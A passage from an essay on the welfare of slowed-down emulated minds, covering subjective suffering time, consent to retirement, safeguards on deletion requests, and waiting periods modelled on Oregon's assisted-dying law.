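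Slowness offers some protection against prolonged suffering. If it takes a calendar week for anyone to notice that something is wrong, a kilo-em suffers for 19 subjective years, but a milli-em suffers for ten minutes. A spur that has to keep a secret for a calendar year would spend less than nine hours alone as a milli-em, and half a minute as a micro-em. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a fast AI's pain is more urgent than a human's, because more subjective pain fits into each second of delay. By the same reasoning, a milli-em's pain is a thousand times less urgent than a human's, though the two would be equally urgent if calendar time counted instead.

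The protection works only if somebody checks on the em. A milli-em that nobody looks after for a thousand calendar years would suffer for a subjective year. Its operator could automatically record its mood or let it call for help with a single command, and either would cost little compared with running it.

An em's agreement to retire also has to be its own. A spur remembers that its original accepted the arrangement, but neither of them knew what retirement would be like, and the spur is the one who has to live it. Somebody should ask the spur again when the task is finished, while it still runs at working speed. Whoever asks should tell it the planned speed, who else will be there and how long the money is likely to last. A five-minute conversation would cost about 8 percent of a milli-em's fund with monthly doubling.

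A retiree would also need to be able to choose deletion later. Egan's copy found that its original had disabled the exit, and a retiree could easily be trapped the same way if its operator earned rent from keeping it running. The opposite abuse is just as likely, since an heir or landlord who wanted the hardware back might press an unhappy em to ask for deletion, or fake a request on its behalf. Whoever confirms the request should have no claim on the fund.

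A waiting period would be hard to arrange. Oregon's original law on assisted dying required at least 15 days between a patient's two spoken requests. For a milli-em, 15 subjective days would last 41 calendar years, while 15 calendar days would leave less than 22 subjective minutes to reconsider. It could think at working speed, but that would cost more than 300 times the whole retirement fund with monthly doubling.

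As a compromise, a retiree that wants to stop could go into storage immediately, which would end any suffering. Before retiring, it could have left instructions about when to wake it and ask again, for example after its friends had arrived or once its savings could pay for a faster life. A retiree that was unhappy because it was alone or too slow might well change its mind under better conditions.

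Some ems would refuse this compromise, with good reason. An archive copy can't check who restarts it or for what purpose, and it might be stolen. For an em that wants to be sure nothing more will happen to it, the right to end has to include the right to have every archive copy deleted.
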